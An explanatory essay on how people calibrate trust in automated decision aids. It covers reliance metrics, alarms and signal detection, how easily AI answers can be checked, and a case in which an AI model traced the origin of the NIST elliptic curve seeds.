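# Calibrating human trust in automated decision aids: when people can check a machine's answers and when they cannot

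## What calibrated trust in a machine means

A decision aid is a machine that gives a person an alert, a classification, a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the person. Examples include a collision warning in a cockpit, a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist, and a chatbot when someone asks it which of two job offers to take. People who use decision aids sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes reject right advice. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have tried to explain both mistakes, often in terms of people's trust in the machine. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

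Suppose an aid on a warship labels each radar contact as friend or threat and is right in 90 of 100 cases. An operator sees the label and decides whether to follow it. The operator can check the label by radio, or against a list of scheduled flights and the contact's course and height, but does not always have time. The 90 per cent accuracy rate is a worse guide than it seems to how far the operator should trust the aid.

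### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. Most of the field uses this definition. Both conditions must hold. An operator who has just watched a helicopter take off from the ship's own deck already knows it is friendly, so accepting the label "friend" requires no trust.

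Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while other researchers define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See chose their definition because people do not always act on their attitudes. They drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's answer, whatever the person feels about it.

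Trust and reliance can easily differ. Suppose a fast contact is forty seconds away and the aid labels it a threat. The operator has seen the aid make mistakes all week and distrusts it, but has no time to try the radio, and so follows the label. Someone who saw only the behaviour would think the operator trusted the aid. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, found both patterns in research on AI. People say they trust a system and then don't use it. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

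A machine's trustworthiness is how well it performs for the purpose and in the conditions at hand. A software update could lift the radar aid from 90 right answers in 100 to 95 overnight, but nobody would trust it more until they noticed the improvement or heard about it. Everett and colleagues also point out that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot build in trust, because people base their trust on whatever cues they have.

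Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for machines. They argue that people trust other people, who can bear them good will or betray them, but only rely on machines, as they would on a chair. They may be right about the concept. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and cite participants who found "I trust the AI" a natural sentence and "I trust the moon" an odd one. Whether or not this attitude is a mistake, people have it and it affects what they do.

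Lee and See give three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and has done. An operator might remember, for example, that the aid labelled yesterday's contacts correctly. Process is how the machine works. The operator might know that the aid combines a contact's transponder reply with its speed and height, and think this a sensible method. Purpose is why the designers built it. The operator might know that they meant the aid for open ocean, and that the ship is now lying off a busy civil airport. People also infer one basis from another, guessing the method from the results or the results from the method. According to the research that Lee and See review, trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, and trust based on reliable performance alone is more fragile than trust based on an understanding of motives. Unlike the other two bases, performance can inform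 trust only if somebody finds out whether the machine's answers were right.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches trustworthiness. The radar aid can illustrate all three if we add some invented details to its 90 per cent figure. Suppose rain and waves clutter the radar picture for 20 contacts in every 100, and an operator without the aid identifies 80 per cent of contacts correctly in any weather.

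| Conditions | Contacts | Aid right | Operator alone right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 78 | 64 |
| Cluttered | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. An operator who has just seen the aid get fifty contacts right in a row, and now expects it to be right 99 times in 100, sits above the line. One who saw two blunders in the first hour and expects 60 in 100 sits below it. (Treating an attitude as an expected score is a simplification, and measuring either trust or reliance properly is a problem of its own.)

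Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in trustworthiness. Suppose an operator has noticed that clutter makes the aid less accurate, and expects it to be right 91 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 86 per cent in clutter. Averaged over all contacts, these expectations equal the aid's true accuracy of 90 per cent, so the operator is perfectly calibrated overall. But the aid is actually right 97.5 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 60 per cent in clutter. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because a large change in the aid's accuracy produces only a small change in trust.

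Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular time or part of the machine. When temporal specificity is low, the operator's trust reflects the aid's long-run record and does not change when a squall comes in, even though the aid will be wrong in two cases out of five for the next hour. Functional specificity concerns the parts of the machine. Suppose that 12 of the 100 contacts are real threats, and that the aid catches 11 of them but also labels 9 friendly contacts as threats. It is still right about 90 contacts, but its "friend" label is correct 79 times out of 80 and its "threat" label only 11 times out of 20. An operator who trusts both labels at 90 per cent trusts "friend" slightly too little and "threat" far too much.

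An operator who always follows the aid gets 90 contacts right, and one who always ignores it gets 80. One who follows it in clear conditions and works alone in clutter gets 94 right, 78 in clear conditions and 16 in clutter. An operator who trusts the aid equally on every contact can't match that. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, examines whether trust matches what a system can do under the conditions users actually face, and notes that many experiments still collect only one overall rating.

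An operator with calibrated trust will still make some wrong decisions. The operator who scores 94 follows two wrong labels in clear weather, although following them was reasonable given what the operator knew. Calibrated trust also doesn't determine what to do with a label, because that depends on the consequences of being wrong. A label that is right 11 times out of 20 is easily reliable enough to justify pointing a camera at a contact, but far from reliable enough to justify firing a missile at it.

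### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), published seven years before Lee and See's paper, classified the problems that arise when people work with automation. Its four terms, "use", "misuse", "disuse" and "abuse", are still common.

Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. A radar operator who switches the aid on in clear weather and off in a squall is using it in this sense. Trust, workload and risk all affect the choice, which Parasuraman and Riley thought was hard to predict because people differ so much.

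Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. These tendencies are usually called complacency and automation bias. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the most common cause of disuse is false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare the danger is. If the ship with the radar aid moves to quieter waters, where only 1 contact in 100 is a threat, and the aid's detection ability stays the same, it still gets about 90 of 100 contacts right. But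 it now raises about eleven false warnings for every true one, so a "threat" label is correct roughly one time in twelve. An operator who ignores the warnings because most are false will also miss the real threat.

Parasuraman and Riley use the word "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. A collision on the Washington Metro is an example. In November 1995, managers there responded to a rise in flat spots on train wheels by ending routine manual driving, even in bad weather. On the night of 6 January 1996, a train under automatic control slid past the platform at Shady Grove, the end of the line, and hit a parked train, killing the moving train's operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, blamed management in its *Safety Recommendation* (1996). The automatic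 control system was safe only if trains could slow by at least 1.65 miles per hour every second, but the cars' anti-skid units guaranteed only 0.88 on very slippery rails. Controllers also lacked the authority to act on their own judgement. Better calibrated trust among the staff would have changed little here, because the rules left them almost nothing to decide.

"More trust" cannot be the goal, because raising everyone's trust in the radar aid would prevent some disuse but cause some misuse, and which effect was larger would depend on the weather. Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better, and prefer trustworthy AI to AI that people merely trust. For the same reason, a study that finds a rise in trust cannot show that the rise was an improvement unless it compares that trust with how good the system was. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations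 for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that set out to calibrate trust and kept 96. They excluded studies that lacked this comparison, such as those that showed only that an explanation raised people's trust.

"Trust machines less" is no better as general advice. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure how prone people were to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as prone to complacency caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people at the other end of the scale. This is weak evidence because it comes from one experiment, and Lee and See offer only a tentative explanation, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

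### From control rooms to general-purpose advisers

The field began with machines that had narrow jobs. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that people who monitor automated industrial plants need knowledge for unusual situations that they can develop only by using it, and that automation takes away their chances to do so. The next large body of work was on aviation. A 1990s report from the US National Academies described more than a decade of research on cockpit automation and its unexpected effects on crews, along with similar findings from medicine, shipping, ground transport and process control. Alarms were common in all of these settings. Computer-based advice came into use during the same period. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of calibrating a user's trust in decision aids to a model that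 Bonnie Muir published in 1987.

An alarm or an autopilot does a few things, and an operator who works with it for months can learn how well it does each of them. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, answers questions about tax law, rashes and computer code in the same fluent prose but with very different reliability. Functional specificity now requires some idea of a machine's reliability on questions nobody has yet asked it, whereas with older automation it meant telling a handful of modes apart.

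People generalise from the answers they have seen to those they have not. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) models this with a "human generalization function", which describes how seeing a model answer one question changes a person's belief about whether it can answer another. The paper imagines one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus will naturally give it single-variable problems, which it will get wrong, while a user of the first model soon learns to ask it only for arithmetic. The better model can therefore make more errors in use, because people misjudge which questions it can answer.

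There is some evidence that people trust a general-purpose system more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the AI agent OpenClaw for five tasks. Their trust was highest for a recommendation they were free to ignore (an average rating of 3.95) and lowest for drafting an email (3.10), where they also most wanted to approve the action first. The paper describes this as trust calibrated per task, which seems too generous. The students were sensibly wary of an act they could not take back, but being wary of consequences is different from knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

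The radar aid's figure of 90 in 100 exists because somebody compared its labels with what the contacts turned out to be. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) objects that the idea of calibration presupposes an "oracle" that can judge whether outputs are correct, and that researchers have stretched the idea to decisions where no oracle exists. Even the radar operator can check only some of the labels. When a contact lands at the civil airport on schedule, the operator learns that "friend" was right, but if it turns away over the horizon, nobody ever finds out what it was. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses the term epistemic dependence for the position of people who cannot verify a system's answers and must rely on the cues they can observe. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently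 Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to a language model's reliability when they received feedback on its answers, and failed to when they did not. Much of the advice that people now take from machines comes without such feedback.

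## Measuring whether people rely on a machine at the right times

Since trust is an attitude, the simplest way to measure it is to ask people. The questionnaire researchers use most to measure trust in machines comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from how people understand the word "trust", rather than from theories of trust as earlier questionnaires had.

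Jian and colleagues first had seven graduate students of linguistics and English sort candidate words by whether they related to trust. Another 120 people then rated how closely each of 96 words went with trust or with distrust. The two sets of ratings had strong negative correlations, about −0.95, so the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Finally, participants compared words in pairs, and the researchers used the resulting clusters to write 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". People rate each statement from 1 to 7.

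The scores are higher for better machines. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), two groups of 270 Americans read short stories about AI systems such as a self-driving car. Scores were much higher when the system performed well or acted with integrity. Statistical models that included the scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in whether people said they would use the system. But the same paper found that the questionnaire's statements fall into two related groups, which fits poorly with a single scale. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also found that the questionnaire skews answers toward the positive, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019).

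A bigger difficulty is that a trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 90 per cent. Researchers can see whether scores rise when the machine improves, but not whether they have risen far enough. Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for observed behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

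### Two operators who follow equally often

Behaviour needs careful measurement too. Suppose two operators each work through 100 contacts with the radar aid, which labels 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly. The aid has only two possible labels, so an operator who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels followed (of 90) | 85 | 90 |
| Wrong labels followed (of 10) | 8 | 3 |
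| Total followed | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 2 | 7 |
| Final answers correct | 87 | 97 |

Both operators followed 93 labels, but A did worse than the aid alone and B did much better. An operator who follows 93 labels could get anywhere from 83 to 97 right, depending on which seven they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If an AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, their accuracy can be anything from 33 to 100 per cent.

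Final accuracy is a better measure than the rate of following, but it can also mislead. Operator A could go from 87 to 90 by accepting every label without judgement. Something similar seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice about as often as before, 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without. The explanations made them more inclined to follow advice, whether right or wrong, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better judgement.

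### Counting only the disagreements

If an operator was going to say "friend" anyway and the aid says "friend", nobody can tell whether the operator relied on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then drop the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

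- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Working alone, an operator gets 80 of the 100 contacts right. Suppose that, for both A and B, the operator's first answer and the aid's label are both right for 72 contacts and both wrong for 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the aid is right 18 times and the operator 8 times. Suppose also that neither operator changes an answer the aid agrees with.

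A then accepts the aid's correction 13 times out of 18 (a RAIR of 72 per cent) but rejects its mistakes only 2 times out of 8 (an RSR of 25 per cent). B has a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of 88 per cent. The method also shows that the aid misled A six times, not eight, because A would have got the other two contacts wrong anyway.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies these measures to advice from language models and adds a ratio, the rate of switching to right advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice. The ratio is 8 for B and 0.96 for A, so A is slightly more likely to switch to the aid's advice when it is wrong than when it is right.

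Schemmer and colleagues also work out when a person improves on the machine's accuracy. The machine errors the person catches must outnumber the right answers the person rejects, or in their notation, RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA. IA is the number of disagreements in which the person was right at first (8 here), and CA is the number in which the machine was right (18). A catches 2 errors and rejects 5 right answers, while B catches 7 and rejects none, so only B meets the condition.

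The researchers tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software advising them was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that half its answers would be wrong. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the software had a RAIR of 39 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the rest, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR hardly differed (69 and 72 per cent).

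Average trust was also almost the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no effect. People who reported more trust had a slightly higher RAIR and a slightly lower RSR, meaning they accepted more good advice and more bad advice. A trust score of this kind gives some indication of how readily a person follows a machine, but very little of whether they do so at the right times.

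RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions, which is a reason to report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

One drawback of the method is that people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it straight away. Schemmer and colleagues think this may explain the low RAIR in their experiment. The method would also be hard to use on a ship, where an operator may have no time to answer twice.

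### Following too often, or following the wrong answers

Operator A would have done better by following the aid every time, which looks like under-reliance, but 8 of A's 13 errors came from following wrong labels, which looks like over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual case-by-case definition produces contradictions like this because it doesn't separate following a machine too often or too rarely overall from following it on the wrong occasions.

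To separate the two, they imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who chooses, in each case, between the person's first answer and the machine's. They calculate three scores for this decision-maker and compare them with P, the score that the real person achieved:

- R₀, the baseline, is the best score from always choosing the same source.
- R, the benchmark, is the best score from using all the available information about each case.
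- Rᵐ is the best score for someone who must side with the machine in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.

The two losses are then:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − P) ÷ (R − R₀)

For the radar aid, R₀ is 90, the score from always following it. If a close look at a contact always revealed whether the aid or the operator was right, R would be 98, because the only remaining errors would be the two contacts that the aid and the operator both got wrong. A and B each sided with the aid in 19 of the 26 disagreements. The highest score possible with that split comes from following the aid in the 18 cases where it was right and in one where it was wrong, so Rᵐ is 97.

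Both operators therefore have a reliance loss of 1/8. B's discrimination loss is zero, while A's is 10/8, which exceeds 1 because A fell below the baseline. Of the 11 contacts that separate A from the benchmark, one is due to following the aid slightly too often and ten are due to following it on the wrong contacts, so advising A to trust the aid a little more or a little less would barely help.

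The benchmark is the method's weak point, because nobody knows exactly how much can be learned from the available information. If the weather were the only clue, the best an operator could expect would be 94, and B's 97 would be partly luck. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. The upper estimate in effect gives the decision-maker hindsight, and the lower one groups similar cases together. Their conclusions held under both.

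Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs beat either partner alone, but explanations brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

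In another study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Telling them the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. But the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from also considering the participants' judgments.

In the last experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's answer from the start. This supports the worry about asking people to answer twice, because doing so seems to change the behaviour it is used to measure.

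### Alarms and silence

An alarm is a decision aid with two possible answers, sounding or staying silent. Researchers describe how well it works using signal detection theory, which was developed in the 1950s partly for the problem of spotting aircraft on radar. An alarm measures something, such as the density of smoke, and sounds when the reading passes a threshold. It can sound for a real event (a hit), stay silent during one (a miss), sound when there is no event (a false alarm) or correctly stay silent.

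The theory separates two properties of the alarm, sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the alarm's readings distinguish real events from everything else. It is usually measured as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The threshold is the reading at which the designers set the alarm to go off. Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms without changing sensitivity. The same two properties apply to a person deciding whether to accept a machine's answers. Of the losses that Guo and colleagues separate, discrimination loss corresponds roughly to poor sensitivity, and reliance loss to a badly placed threshold.

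The radar aid's warnings were mostly false in quieter waters, where threats were rare, and the same can happen to a far more sensitive alarm. Suppose an event is present in 1 of every 1,000 readings, and the alarm detects 99 per cent of events and sounds falsely on 1 per cent of the other readings. Over 100,000 readings there are 100 events and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 readings without an event. So 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of readings with an event, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

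Share of alarms that are real = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

The designers could raise the threshold until the alarm missed 10 events in 100 instead of 1. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rate would then fall to about 0.04 per cent, and about 70 per cent of alarms would be real.

Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a count of correct decisions doesn't measure. With the original threshold, an operator who acts on every alarm makes the right decision on 99 per cent of readings. An operator who never acts is right on 99.9 per cent but misses every event. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if missing an event does more harm than about ten wasted responses. Guo and colleagues account for this by scoring decisions by their payoffs, so a serious mistake can count for more than a minor one.

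Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is holding back or attending to something else while it is silent. Researchers can measure compliance by how often and how quickly operators respond to alarms, and reliance on silence by how seldom they check the raw readings when no alarm has sounded. One would expect false alarms to reduce mainly compliance, and misses to reduce mainly reliance on silence.

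In the example, an alarm is false about ten times in eleven, while silence is wrong about once in 99,000 readings. A well-calibrated operator would rarely doubt the silence, but would check an alarm before doing anything drastic. A single figure for how often the operator follows the machine hides this difference, because an operator who ignores every alarm still agrees with the machine on 98.9 per cent of readings.

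### What studies measure now

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on whether people follow AI advice at the right times. Their search returned 729 results, and 22 studies met their criteria. Sixteen of these studies reported final accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). In 20 studies, people answered both before and after seeing the advice.

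The review finds three definitions of appropriate reliance in use. The traditional one, in ten studies, compares the advice with the final decision and ignores what the person thought at first. Ten studies use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two look at "dominance", meaning whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. The definitions give different names to the same behaviour:

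| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

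A person who drops a wrong answer for a right one is relying appropriately under the first two definitions and "over-relying" under the third.

Two papers could also report very different levels of over-reliance for people who behaved identically. Operator A followed 8 of the aid's 10 wrong labels, so the traditional rate of over-reliance is 80 per cent. If we count only the cases where A's first answer was right, A gave way in 6 of 8, or 75 per cent. The review's formula divides those 6 cases by all 26 disagreements, which gives 23 per cent. Some studies of reliance don't record whether people follow an aid's answers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each in future.

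Another limitation is that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, mostly recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies treat each decision separately, although people's reliance may change as they get to know a system.

All of these measures suit a machine that gives one answer at a time. For numerical forecasts, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the machine's figure, divided by the gap between that figure and their first estimate. If an operator expects a ship in 60 minutes, the aid predicts 40 and the operator settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. But Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that conversations with language models don't fit this one-answer pattern. Someone who writes a report with a chatbot over twenty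 messages may take its outline, reject one of its claims and reword another, so there is no clear first answer to compare with the last.

They suggest comparing drafts with finished texts, recording whether users open the sources a model cites, and planting errors to see how often users accept them. For questions with no agreed right answer, such as which job to take, they would look at the outcome, perhaps weeks later. On this view, a person over-relied if they relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted. That seems too harsh, because someone who takes sensible advice and then has bad luck would count as over-relying.

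## What makes a machine's answer easy or hard to check

Researchers who run an experiment on reliance know which of the machine's answers are wrong because they chose the questions. Outside the laboratory, people have to find out for themselves by comparing the answer with something other than the machine's own output, such as evidence, a calculation, the eventual outcome or their own work. For example, a radar operator can check how an aid has identified a contact by radioing the contact to ask who it is, but not by asking the aid whether it is sure.

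Checkability is how easily, quickly and reliably a given person can find out whether an answer is right. It depends on how much effort the check takes compared with working out the answer, how long the truth takes to appear, how often the check catches a mistake, what skill it needs, and whether a right answer exists. An answer can be easy to check in one of these respects and hard in another. The radio call takes seconds, but a hostile pilot can lie. Watching where the contact goes takes no effort and is much more reliable, but the operator may learn the truth too late to use it.

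### Harder to find than to check

Many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test for AI systems that search the web, can require searching hundreds of websites, but someone given a proposed answer can check it directly. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a creativity test that asks for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer, "sky", but everyone can see that it is right.

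For other tasks, checking an answer is as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and the advice to "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to give but years to test. Chatbots widen the gap because they can write an essay in seconds, while the reader still needs hours to check it. When checking takes as long as doing the work, people can save time only by accepting some of the machine's answers unchecked.

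Preparation can make an answer easier to check. Wei's example is a math competition problem, where anyone with the answer key can mark a proposed answer at once. Similarly, programmers write a set of tests and run every new version of a program against it. The radar operator's list of scheduled flights works the same way, since somebody else did most of the checking before the contact appeared.

The value of a machine's suggestions depends heavily on how hard they are to check. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham sketches a model in which a person has a number of ideas and must pay to learn the value of each. Suppose each idea is equally likely to have any value from $0 to $100, and the person can stop checking once they find one good enough. If a check costs $2, one idea is worth $48 on average after paying for the check, and ten are worth about $79. If a check costs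 $32, one idea is worth $18 and ten are worth only $20. A machine that produces many ideas therefore adds a great deal of value when checks are cheap, but almost none when they are expensive.

An easy check helps only if someone does it. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball. Adding the two prices shows that this is wrong, because the total would be $1.20. Yet the share of students who gave a wrong intuitive answer ranged from about half at the most selective American universities to 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones.

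### Why machines tend to be better at what someone can check

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. This needs some way to score the attempts. According to Wei, training works best when

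- everyone agrees what a good solution is,
- a check takes seconds,
- many checks can run at once,
- the score closely follows the real quality of the solution, and
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, and not only marked right or wrong.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. This problem has all five properties and is well suited to Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes and tests solutions. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

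The mechanism is convincing, but Wei's evidence from benchmarks is weaker than it looks. Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have much less information about AI's progress on hard-to-verify tasks, and can't conclude from benchmarks alone that progress on these tasks has been slower.

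The law also concerns checks available to the people who train the model, which users may not have. Engineers could train the radar aid on recordings of old contacts that the navy later identified. The aid might become very accurate, but an operator looking at a new contact would have no confirmed identity to check its answer against.

Still, the two kinds of checkability often go together. A sudoku solution is as easy for a player to verify as for a training program, while nobody has a quick test for a diet. If Wei is right, people who judge a machine by the answers they can check will tend to see its best work. Someone who confirms fifty of a chatbot's calculations and then asks it how to handle a quarrel with a brother has moved from a task that its developers could score automatically to one that they could not, so the correct calculations are poor evidence that the advice will be good.

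### The origin of the NIST seeds

A problem from cryptography shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. Websites and software publishers commonly prove that they are genuine with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves for this purpose. Each came from a 160-bit number called a seed, which a scrambling function called a hash turned into part of the curve's formula. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some cryptographers suspected that it had picked seeds that would produce weak curves. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that they had some reason to, because the NSA did put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator.

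Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, remembered hashing a joke sentence but not its exact words. In October 2023, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward to anyone who could find the sentence, and quoted a recollection that it was something like "Jerry deserves a raise." Testing a guess took almost no effort, since a computer could hash it and compare the result with the published seed. Solinas had already tried every similar phrase he could think of. But each failure ruled out only one sentence, and gave searchers little reason to doubt that the sentence existed.

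In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic asked an internal version of its model Claude where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee didn't mention the theory that the seeds came from a sentence, and that Claude took less than 30 minutes. The theory was wrong. "It's just timestamps," says Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Somebody had started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, from the computer's clock, taken its output 20 bytes at a time, and discarded the candidates that didn't give a valid curve.

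In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking this by writing a new program to carry out the same procedure. If the generator starts from the clock reading for 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The published seed is 40 hexadecimal digits long, so a chance match is practically impossible. The check takes some skill, but a programmer who could never have found the answer can confirm it without trusting Claude or Anthropic.

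### What a successful check leaves open

Valsorda's program established where the numbers came from. People had worried that the NSA had weakened the curves, and Cook writes that the researchers showed it had not. The program alone does not show that, but Valsorda supports it with an additional argument. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to plant a weakness that used 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or about a thousand billion billion possibilities. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had only about a billion possibilities.

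This makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible and rules out the technique that Bernstein and Lange described. But the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as appeared in the standards, and nobody has explained why half are missing. Cook concludes that Solinas acted in good faith. That is probably true, but it is a judgement about the intentions of someone who has died, and a program can't confirm it as one confirmed the seeds.

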